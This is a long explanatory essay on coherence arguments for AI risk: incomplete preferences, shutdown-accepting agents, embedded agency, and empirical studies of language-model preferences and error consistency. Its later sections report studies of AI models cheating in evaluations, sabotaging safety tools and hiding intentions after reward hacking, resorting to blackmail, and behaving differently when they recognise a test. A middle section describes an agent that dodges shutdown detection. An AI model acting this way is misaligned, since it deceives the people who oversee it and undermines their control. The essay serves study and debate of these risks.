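After the draw, a utility function describes the committee. If David has lost his veto, the committee ranks pepperoni first, then anchovy, then mushroom. If he has kept it, pepperoni and anchovy are tied above mushroom. The same method works whenever a committee prefers one option to another and can't compare either with a third, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them. Wentworth wrote that Soares had convinced him his earlier post was wrong.

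He and Lorell also listed weaknesses in the new argument. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they accept or refuse a swap, which is odd. And if they expect different offers, there may be no lottery that both find attractive.

Thornley objected that the committee loses out because of its rule for swapping, not because of its preferences. An agent that looks ahead can see that accepting anchovy will lead to pepperoni, so it can make both swaps without deciding whether it prefers anchovy to mushroom. An agent that doesn't look ahead won't know what it missed, so it has no reason to change. A developer might notice the missed swap and complete the agent's preferences. Thornley thinks developers should instead keep the preferences incomplete, because he hopes to use such preferences to build AI that accepts shutdown.

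### Gaps that last

Thornley had already argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorems people usually cite don't rule out incomplete preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness as an axiom and doesn't involve losses. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

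Thornley's example of incomplete preferences is someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they valued the two equally, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. Most people still couldn't choose, so they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

A gap does seem to allow a money pump. Suppose the owner of an egg and a dollar swaps both for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against the owner's preferences, but the owner has lost the dollar. Thornley proposes never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Under this policy, the owner keeps the album after giving up the egg and the dollar. This doesn't go against any preference, since the owner never preferred the egg to the album.

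Sami Petersen generalized this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His rule lets an agent follow any plan that is acceptable to it now, as long as the plan wasn't worse than one it could have chosen earlier. He proved that an agent that plans ahead with this rule never accepts a sure loss and never misses a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. That answers Soares's complaint about the committee without requiring the agent to bargain until it has a utility function.

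Critics then worried that the agent's past choices would gradually fill the gaps in its preferences until it behaved as if they were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. He proved that it doesn't happen if the agent's later choices involve only options it already knew about. Unexpected new options can cause some trammelling, but only up to a limit. Suppose an agent can compare any two eggs and any two albums, but never an egg with an album. However many choices it faces, the rule will always leave it free to choose between at least two options. These proofs don't cover cases in which the agent faces both unexpected options and chance events.

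Wentworth objected that Petersen's proposal "frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that favor that plan. If the plan involved preventing the shutdown button from being pressed, it wouldn't help that the agent had originally found another plan just as acceptable. Petersen replied that the agent's preferences still have gaps, since it might choose differently if it faced the same options again. He agreed that his rule isn't enough to make an agent accept shutdown, which is why Thornley's proposal includes further requirements.

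Another commenter described how an agent with incomplete preferences might misbehave. It could arrange to wake up later in better circumstances, then let people switch it off to avoid detection. It would have no preference between being on and being off, but it would prefer being on later to being on now, and it would accept being off in the meantime. An agent that never misses a sure gain has to take such opportunities when it sees them. So Petersen's result supports incomplete preferences as a possible endpoint, but it also suggests that they wouldn't be safe on their own.

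Gaps in preferences also create a problem besides the loss of money. It seems obvious that anyone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that agents with incomplete preferences and a rich enough range of options can't satisfy both this principle and the independence axiom. That might bother philosophers more than developers, since it isn't clear that violating either one would make an AI worse at its job.

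### Agents that don't update

Scott Garrabrant, who has worked on the theory of agents, doubts that ideal agents need to satisfy independence. The usual argument for independence is the money pump with the switch and the two dice, in which a person changes their mind after seeing the first die. Garrabrant says arguments like this assume that after an observation, the agent stops caring about how things would have gone if it had observed something else.

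Some decision theorists think that an ideal agent wouldn't do that. Imagine a perfect predictor who tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $50. If it lands heads, you get $1 million, but only if the predictor knows you would have paid after tails. Someone who has seen tails has nothing left to gain by paying. But before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $50 = $499,975.

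An updateless agent chooses the best policy from the start and sticks to it whatever it observes, so it pays the $50.

An agent like this can have Allais preferences without losing money to the switch. It prefers a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B. When the first die shows a 9, it still judges its policy as a whole, so it leaves the switch at B. It has paid one penny for the gamble it wanted, and it has no reason to adopt independence.

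Garrabrant claims only that a rational agent doesn't need a utility function, not that it can't have one. He doesn't expect AI systems to be updateless, at least until people have lost control of them, but he thinks that systems that understand and modify themselves might quickly become updateless. If he is right, the same process that was supposed to turn AI into an expected utility maximizer could produce something else. However, people usually define updateless agents as choosing the policy with the highest expected utility, and nobody has worked out a full alternative.

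### Agents inside their world

AIXI has a more basic problem than its need for unlimited computing power. Hutter designed it as an agent that interacts with the world from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game. Real AI systems run on computers that use electricity, give off heat and can break. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Garrabrant and Abram Demski point out that an agent like AIXI has to be larger than its environment, while any real agent is smaller.

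The difference matters for shutdown because AIXI assumes that nothing in the world can overwrite its policy. It therefore cannot correctly model people changing its goals, something that idealized maximizers supposedly resist.

We can learn from frictionless planes even though they are physically impossible, so the physical impossibility of idealized maximizers doesn't show that we can learn nothing from them, as some critics conclude. AIXI has an exact definition once someone has chosen a programming language, unlike Norton's infinite sphere, which can't exist even as a mathematical object. But giving a real system more computing power doesn't bring it any closer to being outside the world, as AIXI is. A larger computer is still a physical object that people can unplug, and it gives off more heat than a small one. So the limit system exists mathematically, but real AI systems don't seem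 to be approaching it.

AI systems might be approaching an ideal agent that is part of its world. One simple way to define such an agent is to have AIXI predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter show that if an adversary picks the actions, this agent may never reliably learn the pattern, even in a world that just repeats each action back to it. They don't know whether it would also fail when it picks its own actions.

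A better approach uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. It avoids paradoxes by sometimes answering at random. With such an oracle, AIXI can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version, partly because an ordinary program could get ever closer to it. Their main reservation is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it may not reveal much about how a limited agent would improve itself.

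*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to define an ideal embedded agent, which predicts its own behavior along with the rest of the world. This agent can act quite differently from AIXI. For example, in one game between two copies of an agent, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats its copy's choice as independent of its own will defect, because defecting earns more whatever the copy does, so both copies end up with 1 point. The embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it compares 3 points for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

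Both agents maximize expected reward, but they disagree about how an action bears on what others will do. The embedded-agent objection is therefore compatible with the claim that pressure leads to some kind of maximizer. But what a perfect maximizer would do depends on which kind it is, so people who want to predict how advanced AI systems will treat one another have to specify the kind they mean.

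### Harmless utility functions

Even if AI systems become expected utility maximizers, they will be dangerous only if they have the wrong kind of utility function. Grace's tidying robot is a harmless maximizer, but it isn't very capable, and one might suspect that the same is true of all harmless maximizers.

A utility maximizer doesn't have to seek extra computing power or a longer life. Suppose a firm trains one program to make as much money as possible by trading. It then builds a second program that gives a utility of 1 to the trade the first program would make if that trade is legal, and to making no trade if it isn't. Every other action gets 0. The second program could be an excellent trader, but it has no use for more computing power or a longer life, since it scores only the action it is taking now. If it added up its scores over time, it would have a reason to keep running and collect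 more of them.

Developers can also limit which actions a system considers. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, but actual chess programs choose only among legal moves. They play far better than any human, and their choice of move doesn't depend on whether someone is about to unplug them.

The usual reply is that chess is a special case, and that the most useful and competitive systems will pursue outcomes in the world, partly because outcomes are often easier to measure than the quality of actions. A trading firm learns every day how much money it has made, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Judging actions also gets harder as AI becomes more capable, because people may not be able to tell whether an action is part of a deception. The firm in the example also had to train an unrestricted profit maximizer first, which would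 be a serious problem if that program was capable enough to be dangerous. A rival that deployed the maximizer itself would save the cost of training a second program and might make more money until it was caught.

Getting caught hurts companies, though. They don't want agents that break the law or give away customers' data, so they have commercial reasons to restrict what their AI does. Those reasons are weaker for a developer that thinks it is in a race to build superintelligence, and they may not apply to AI systems that AI has designed.

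The reply makes it likely that many advanced systems will choose actions partly for their outcomes. But a trading program can pursue this month's profit and still give no weight to what happens next year, or never break the law however much money it would make. To conclude that an AI will resist shutdown and take over, a defender has to argue that competition will also remove these limits. The coherence theorems don't support that argument, because a perfectly coherent agent can have such limits.

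## What measurements of current models show

If optimization pressure makes AI systems more coherent, the most capable language models should be more coherent than weaker ones, since developers have selected them more strongly for good results. In early measurements, more capable models do rank outcomes more consistently. But models don't reliably work harder for the outcomes they rank highly, and greater capability doesn't reliably make their mistakes more consistent.

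### Utilities from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which they would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B". Models sometimes answer the same question differently when it is repeated or the options are swapped, so the researchers asked in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

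They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some noise in the answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into about 84%. If x has an average utility 1 point higher than y, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The better the best-fitting utilities predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are by this measure.

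The utilities fit better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Those models also had more decisive preferences and fewer cycles like the taxi passenger's. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from a model that chose at random.

More capable models also came closer to expected utility theory in their choices about gambles. Under the theory, the utility of a 50% chance of $100 should be halfway between the utilities of $100 and nothing, and the typical deviation from such predictions shrank as capability rose. Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value things as means to other things. In one kind of scenario, one starting point has a 70% chance of leading to a good ending and another has a 20% chance. If the good ending is worth 1, the bad one is worth 0, and the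 starting points matter only for where they lead, they should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models fit this pattern better. This is some evidence of instrumental reasoning, though a model can rate an outcome highly without acting to bring it about.

When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their own highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time, whereas a perfect maximizer would do so every time.

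These results support the pressure premise, at least for stated preferences, but are less clear about the endpoint premise. More capable models gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences change, much as Omohundro's chess robot has reason to resist an update. But they also tended, with some exceptions, to be more opposed to outcomes that give an AI coercive power, so a model's preferences can evidently become less favorable to AI power as they become more coherent.

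We also can't tell from a trend where it will end. Suppose the rate of preference cycles falls from 8% to 4%, 2% and 1% over four generations of models. The rate halves each time, so it would approach zero if this continued. If it fell from 9% to 5%, 3% and 2% instead, its distance from 1% would halve each time, so it would approach 1% and some inconsistency would remain. With noisy measurements, people could easily mistake one series for the other. Even if the rate reached zero, we still wouldn't know whether the model has any goal that shutdown would prevent it from achieving.

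### Doubts about the method

Many critics disliked the forced choice. Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. If a model always does this, each outcome wins half the time once the researchers swap the order, and the method counts the result as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues replied that picking the first option is how some models express indifference, just as a person who doesn't care might always say "the first one".

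That may be right, but the method can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. Someone who can't choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album will also pick one if you insist. Without a test like Thornley's extra dollar, a model's decisiveness isn't evidence enough to conclude that its preferences have no gaps.

Another objection is that small models may be worse at taking the test. Perhaps all the models imitate the same helpful assistant, and the small ones reproduce its answers less accurately. Capability would then improve the imitation without making any underlying preferences more coherent. The researchers found that they could predict a model's utilities from its internal activations, and more accurately in larger models, which suggests that the utilities aren't just an artifact of fitting curves to answers. But a network that imitates a character well would presumably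 also represent what the character likes. If imitation explains the trend, its limit is the perfect predictor from the previous section, which doesn't choose words for their effects.

Superficial changes to the questions had little effect on the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version. The researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, relabeled the options and placed the questions after long software engineering logs. Critics worried more about changes of meaning and persona. The paper's most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. The questions didn't make clear whether saving one group meant letting the other die, and critics doubted that a model had a single utility function if its answers depended on such details. One author agreed that the wording should have been clearer, but said that a question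 with different implications describes a different state of the world, so the utilities needn't match.

This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the claim harder to test. If every change of wording can count as a change of outcome, no set of answers can show that a model is inconsistent. Shah makes the same kind of objection to the coherence theorems.

### Choosing a task and working for an outcome

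In *Utility Engineering*, models chose between hypothetical outcomes, such as receiving a kayak. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they picked. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as alphabetizing words or inventing metaphors. In others, they chose which of two questions to answer or which of two professional assignments to start.

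Again, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. They were also more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task. All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and they generally preferred technical assignments to real estate work. Wang and colleagues think training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work.

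This makes the link between capability and coherence more convincing, because it holds for new questions and when choices have small but real consequences. But each choice affected only the next piece of work. A model could consistently avoid real estate assignments without acting to get fewer of them later.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for an outcome they preferred. They first repeated the forced-choice method with seven models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations, supposedly for a competition. The prompt said that if the entry won, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other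 language models judged pairs of entries without knowing what was at stake.

The researchers also varied the instructions in other ways to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice. The table leaves out ties.

| First entry | Second entry | Judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Told to make a maximum effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
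| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The models' own preferences made no reliable difference to their work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve it.

An agent that cared about these outcomes and believed the prompt would have put more effort into the essays that could save lives. The models' response to the effort instruction shows that they could have written better. They may not have believed that the competition was real. In the comments on *Do LLMs have desires*, an account of the experiment, one of the researchers answered that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion, and that harmful outcomes did change the work in the same kind of prompt. That reply is fairly persuasive, although a model might react to a mention of bioweapons without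 believing that anyone will build them. A model's objections may also affect its effort more than its preferences do.

In the terms Grace and Shah agreed on, these models have at most weak goals about the outcomes they rank. The limiting-case defense is about systems that act on their preferences, so the pressure premise needs a stronger kind of evidence than well-fitting utilities. The result covers seven models, including small ones such as Qwen3.5 9B, and stronger models could behave differently.

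Consistent rankings don't guarantee consistent magnitudes either. Expected utility theory requires magnitudes, because whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much better the prize is. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various things. If a model's answers are $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, its answer for swapping the clock for the lamp should be $10. The researchers concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the answers. These were judgments about other people's preferences, so they don't show what a model itself would choose.

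In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues studied decisions under uncertainty. They asked models for both probability estimates and decisions, then worked out which utilities would make those decisions rational. Wang and colleagues describe the coherence they found as only moderate.

### The hot mess

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that fears of a paperclip maximizer assume a "supercoherent" machine, whereas humans, the smartest animals, have conflicting and changing objectives. He suspected that greater intelligence makes behavior less coherent. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, he worked with Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) on a way to test this using the mistakes that models make.

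They ran the same model on the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average behavior, and variance is how much individual runs differ from that average. For a coding task, they checked whether the model's program passed each of a set of automatic tests. If it passes a test in a fraction p of runs, its error on that test is 1 − p, which splits into

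1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

Imagine three coding agents facing the same two tests. Agent A always passes the first and always fails the second. Agent B passes each test half the time, and agent C passes each in nine runs out of ten. Averaged over the two tests, their errors are:

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
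| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. A and B fail equally often, but someone could predict exactly how A will fail. C is by far the best programmer, but it has the highest error-incoherence because its few mistakes are almost all random.

The researchers measured this share for Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. The share rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or the number of actions it took, in every setting. Harder questions tend to lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors varied much more.

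That still doesn't show that thinking for longer makes a model erratic. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the possible answers look justified, whichever model is answering, so the variation would come from the questions. The hot mess paper's own results also suggest that length alone isn't the cause. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the share of error due to variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

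The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias as models grew, so variance tended to make up a larger share of the error, though this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, while Llama 3 models were an exception on the general knowledge test.

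### Networks trained to act as optimizers

In an experiment especially relevant to the limiting-case defense, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a four-dimensional, bowl-shaped function. The function is much steeper in some directions than in others. The networks had about 47,000 to 5 million parameters and learned from 20,000 of the program's runs. The researchers then started each network at thousands of new points and let it take 2,048 steps on its own.

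Larger networks ended up closer to the bottom. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so a growing share of the remaining error came from variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

But both bias² and variance fell as the networks grew. Suppose that a network's bias² falls from 0.05 to 0.0001 while its variance falls from 0.05 to 0.001. Its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 50% to about 91%, but its total error falls to about a ninetieth of what it was, so it behaves far more like the optimizer. If both parts keep shrinking toward zero, the networks approach a perfect optimizer even as their error-incoherence approaches 100%. The experiment therefore doesn't count against the limiting-case defense, which depends on how far a system is from the limit, not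 on how much of that distance is due to bias or variance.

The experiment doesn't do much to support the defense either. The networks learned by copying correct steps, so they got little practice at recovering from their own mistakes. Rewarding a system for the final result would encourage it to learn to recover. The researchers also chose the objective, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary training produces systems that optimize anything.

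### What the remaining mistakes look like

The LessWrong writer RobertM made a similar point about the whole paper in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its tiny error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, but he saw no reason to think this would keep it from pursuing goals contrary to his interests. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

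Some of the paper's authors replied under RobertM's post. One agreed that calling the measure "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Another defended the main idea, arguing that developers work hard to reduce their models' total error but do almost nothing to control how it divides into bias and variance, so it is worth asking what kinds of failures will remain as models improve. If a model does something bad in one run and something unrelated in the next, its copies are less likely to pursue the same bad outcome together.

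This is a good reason to expect many accidents from AI. It is weaker evidence against a takeover, because the tasks in the paper have correct answers and the researchers believed training had rewarded the right thing. They say that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as the other errors disappear. That is the case people worry about when they imagine a paperclip maximizer, and a later section examines experiments on it.

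A model could easily score high for coherence in *Utility Engineering* and low in *The Hot Mess of AI*, so their findings need not conflict. Mazeika and colleagues test whether a model's preferences fit together, using questions that have no correct answer, while Hägele and colleagues test whether a model makes the same mistakes each time. An AI that took the circular taxi ride in every run would have incoherent preferences but perfectly consistent errors. *Utility Engineering* also averages repeated answers before fitting utilities, which removes much of the variation that *The Hot Mess of AI* measures.

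People's intuitions about coherence may not match the sense of coherence that the pressure premise needs. For his 2023 essay, Sohl-Dickstein ran a small survey in which some participants ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. The smarter something seemed to the first group, the less coherent it seemed to the second. One commenter under RobertM's post objected that the questions mixed up having a simple goal with not working against oneself. A thermostat has a simpler goal than Google does, but Google may still pursue its many goals efficiently. Expected utility theory allows a utility function to be as complicated as Google's interests, so only working against oneself would count as incoherence in the sense the premise needs.

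### Agents that cheat or disobey

Tests of AI agents are closer to the situations that worry people, since agents take many actions in sequence and can run into obstacles. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published case studies in which models acted on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or to steer a human coworker. The agents were working toward something, so these failures weren't random. But Anthropic chose the cases to make abstract threats concrete, so they don't show how common this behavior is or whether it grows with capability.

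Models sometimes get around obstacles in tests by cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of text by breaking into a simulated system in an approved way. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried shortcuts or broke the rules, and that GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%.

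Like the laser in Soares's comparison, these agents kept to their target when something was in the way. This modestly supports the pressure premise, since training models to finish tasks may also make them less likely to give up at a barrier. It doesn't show that a model has one goal that persists across tasks.

In one of OpenAI's own tests, a stronger model broke rules less often than an earlier one, which doesn't fit the idea that models simply break rules more as they get closer to being maximizers. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures how often it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a rate of 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra often recognizes when someone is testing it, as the news site Transformer pointed out. A model that respected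 its limits only during tests would also score 0%, so it is hard to know whether Astra would behave as well elsewhere. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, had the same problem with its own tests.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Most of these studies compare models that differ in size, training data and training method at once. A better test of the pressure premise would measure one model's behavior before and after reinforcement learning, which selects directly for results. Some related evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how the training measures success.

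Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* examined a model trained in coding environments that the company had used to develop Claude. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do this. So reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior far outside the tasks it rewards. A defender of the limiting case would expect this if training produces general goals. But it would also happen if a model that learns to cheat picks up the other habits of an untrustworthy character, which needn't be maximizing anything.

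Anthropic's explanation of blackmail in earlier tests makes this second possibility more plausible. The company had found leading models willing to commit blackmail and corporate espionage in fictional scenarios, and some people took the blackmail as a demonstration of instrumental convergence. But Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and that newer models no longer do it.

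If that explanation is right, Claude resorted to blackmail because AIs do so in stories, not because it reasoned that continuing to run would serve its goals. Training a model harder to imitate human text would then make it more like the AIs people write about, while training it harder to earn reward might make it more like a maximizer or change it in some other way. To separate the effects of imitation and reward, researchers could remove stories about hostile AI from the data, train copies of one network on progressively longer tasks, and check at each stage whether the copies resist interruption more often when resisting would help them finish.

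## Will the systems that matter come close enough?

An AI system could become more coherent every year and still be too unlike an idealized maximizer for anyone to learn much about it from the ideal. The arrival premise is that the systems that matter will be close enough to the ideal. Its critics can start from the fact that no hardware can run an exact maximizer.

### Why exact maximization is out of reach

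Suppose an agent has 10 possible actions at each step and must find the best 20-step plan. There are 10²⁰ plans to compare, and a computer that checks a billion billion plans a second would finish in under two minutes. For 40 steps there are 10⁴⁰ plans, and the same computer would need about 300 trillion years. A computer a million times faster could search plans only six steps longer in the same time. Some algorithms can skip many plans, but outside small, well-understood problems they have to guess which ones are safe to ignore.

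Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that this explosion makes any realistic utility function physically impossible to compute. He concludes that AI systems won't converge on means such as gathering resources. That doesn't follow, because people can't compute such a function either, and they still notice that money helps with most of what they want. Heylighen himself explains that organisms cope because they evolved simple internal substitutes for fitness, such as a sense of taste that makes an animal spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. An AI could likewise learn that computing power is usually worth having, without working out where each use of it would lead.

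Heylighen also argues that language models get their goals from users' prompts and have no drive of their own to survive. This is a better reason for doubt, but it concerns the systems' goals rather than what they can compute.

### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), proposed a standard that real programs can meet. They pointed out that a chess program designed to work out the ideal move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, by which time it has lost on the clock. They therefore looked for the best program instead of the best action. An agent is bounded-optimal if, among all the programs l that its machine M can run, it has the one with the highest

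V(l, M, E),

where V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs l in the environments E. Slow thinking lowers V, because the world keeps changing in the meantime.

In one of their examples, an agent has three procedures for making the same decision. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, but only if they finish before a deadline, which is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The slowest procedure has a 30% chance of finishing in time, so running it alone earns 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. The 5-second procedure earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better. The best program can therefore leave out the most accurate procedure.

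Such a program doesn't have to calculate expected utility. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as the designer's way of judging the agent, and the agent need not represent it. On a small enough computer, the best household robot might be Grace's, which follows a long list of if-then rules.

If developers keep improving the software for a fixed machine, the limit is the bounded-optimal program, which may work nothing like a perfect maximizer. This only partly weakens the limiting-case defense, because a bounded-optimal program still gets as much utility as its machine allows. If the designer scores it only on paperclips, and the environments include easy chances to make more of them by avoiding shutdown, the best program will take those chances, whether it calculates that this will make more paperclips or just follows a rule. If the designer also subtracts enough points for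 disobedience, the best program will let people switch it off.

Developers probably won't reach this limit either. Das points out that finding a provably bounded-optimal agent is usually intractable too, and that it isn't obvious which problems to judge the agent on. Russell and Subramanian offered a looser standard, under which a program is good enough if, on a machine k times faster, it would do at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. The factor k measures how much extra hardware speed the program needs to match the best one. In the example with three procedures, they built a general-purpose program that beats the best specialized one when it runs on a machine four times as fast. A developer can make up a factor of 4 by buying faster hardware, which isn't possible for a factor of 10⁵⁰.

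### When errors are worth keeping

Coherence takes computing time, so on limited hardware it can be better to tolerate some errors than to spend time removing them. A commenter on *Agency and Coherence*, a LessWrong post about how selection favors coherent behavior, compared an agent that is always coherent with one that is 1% faster but incoherent in 1% of its steps. Suppose the two race, and a single error means losing. The faster agent has a 0.99ⁿ chance of completing n steps without an error. That chance is above one half for races of up to 68 steps, so the faster agent wins most of them. In a 500-step race, its chance is below 1%.

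Longer tasks can therefore create much stronger pressure for coherence, and developers want AI that can work on its own for weeks. But the calculation assumes that every error is fatal. If the faster agent can notice a failed step and repeat it, it needs an average of 1/0.99 attempts per step, and each attempt takes 0.99 times as long as the slower agent's. The two agents then finish at the same time on average, however long the race is, so being able to recover from mistakes weakens the pressure for coherence.

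It may also have better things to improve, as Bales argued. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that charisma and energy seem to help people succeed much more than immunity to money pumps does.

### Four ways to be close

A system can be close to the ideal in some respects and far from it in others. Four of them matter for the arguments about catastrophe:

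1. Skill: how well the system does the tasks it attempts.
2. Consistency: whether its goals fit together and stay the same across situations.
3. Breadth: how much of the world, and of the future, its goals cover.
4. Readiness: how reliably it takes any opportunity to advance its goals, whatever the means.

Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is extreme on all four dimensions. A chess engine has superhuman skill and always plays to win, but its goal covers a single game and it considers only legal moves. A good accountant may plan decades ahead for her family and still pass up a safe chance to embezzle. More accounting training would make her better at embezzling but no more willing to do it.

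Carlsmith divides an AI's motivation to go rogue into parts that can vary separately from its skill. The AI has some ambition for what it could gain, some aversion to the act itself, some aversion to failing, and some satisfaction with the best option that doesn't involve going rogue. In the opening shutdown example, success was worth 10,000 paperclips and accepting shutdown was worth 100. If we add an aversion to resisting worth I paperclips and treat failure as worth nothing, an AI with a probability p of success resists when

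10,000p − I > 100.

At p = 0.6, an aversion of 7,000 is enough to make the AI accept shutdown. But if the AI becomes more skilled and p rises to 0.8, the left side is 1,000 and the AI resists, even though its goals haven't changed. Only an aversion of at least 9,900 would be enough at every level of skill. A skilled AI may also find a way to take over that its aversions don't cover, such as one that involves no lying.

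### Amodei and his critics

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that the goals of current models are far from those of an idealized maximizer. In the usual argument, as he describes it, developers train a model on many kinds of tasks, gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and the model learns to seek power in general, including in the real world. Amodei objects that its proponents assume a model has a single, coherent, narrow goal and calculates the best means to it. He writes that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be "vastly more psychologically complex".

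On his account, models pick up a huge range of humanlike motivations and characters, or personas, from human writing. Later training mostly selects among these personas. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out the means from the goal alone.

Amodei doesn't think this makes AI safe. He expects some of models' strange behavior to be coherent and persistent, especially as they learn to complete longer tasks, and some of that to be destructive. A model might decide that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat everyone else, or conclude that people deserve to die because they eat animals. It might also have a power-hungry personality. None of this requires a model to be close to a perfect maximizer, so Amodei can reject the arrival premise and still worry about extinction.

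In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Amodei of attacking a straw man. He quotes Yudkowsky's reply that it makes no difference how many things a superintelligence wants. A superintelligence that scores 2 for each paperclip, 3 for each staple and 1,000 for each giant mechanical clock still has a use for all the resources it can get. Writers stick to paperclips because one goal is easier to explain.

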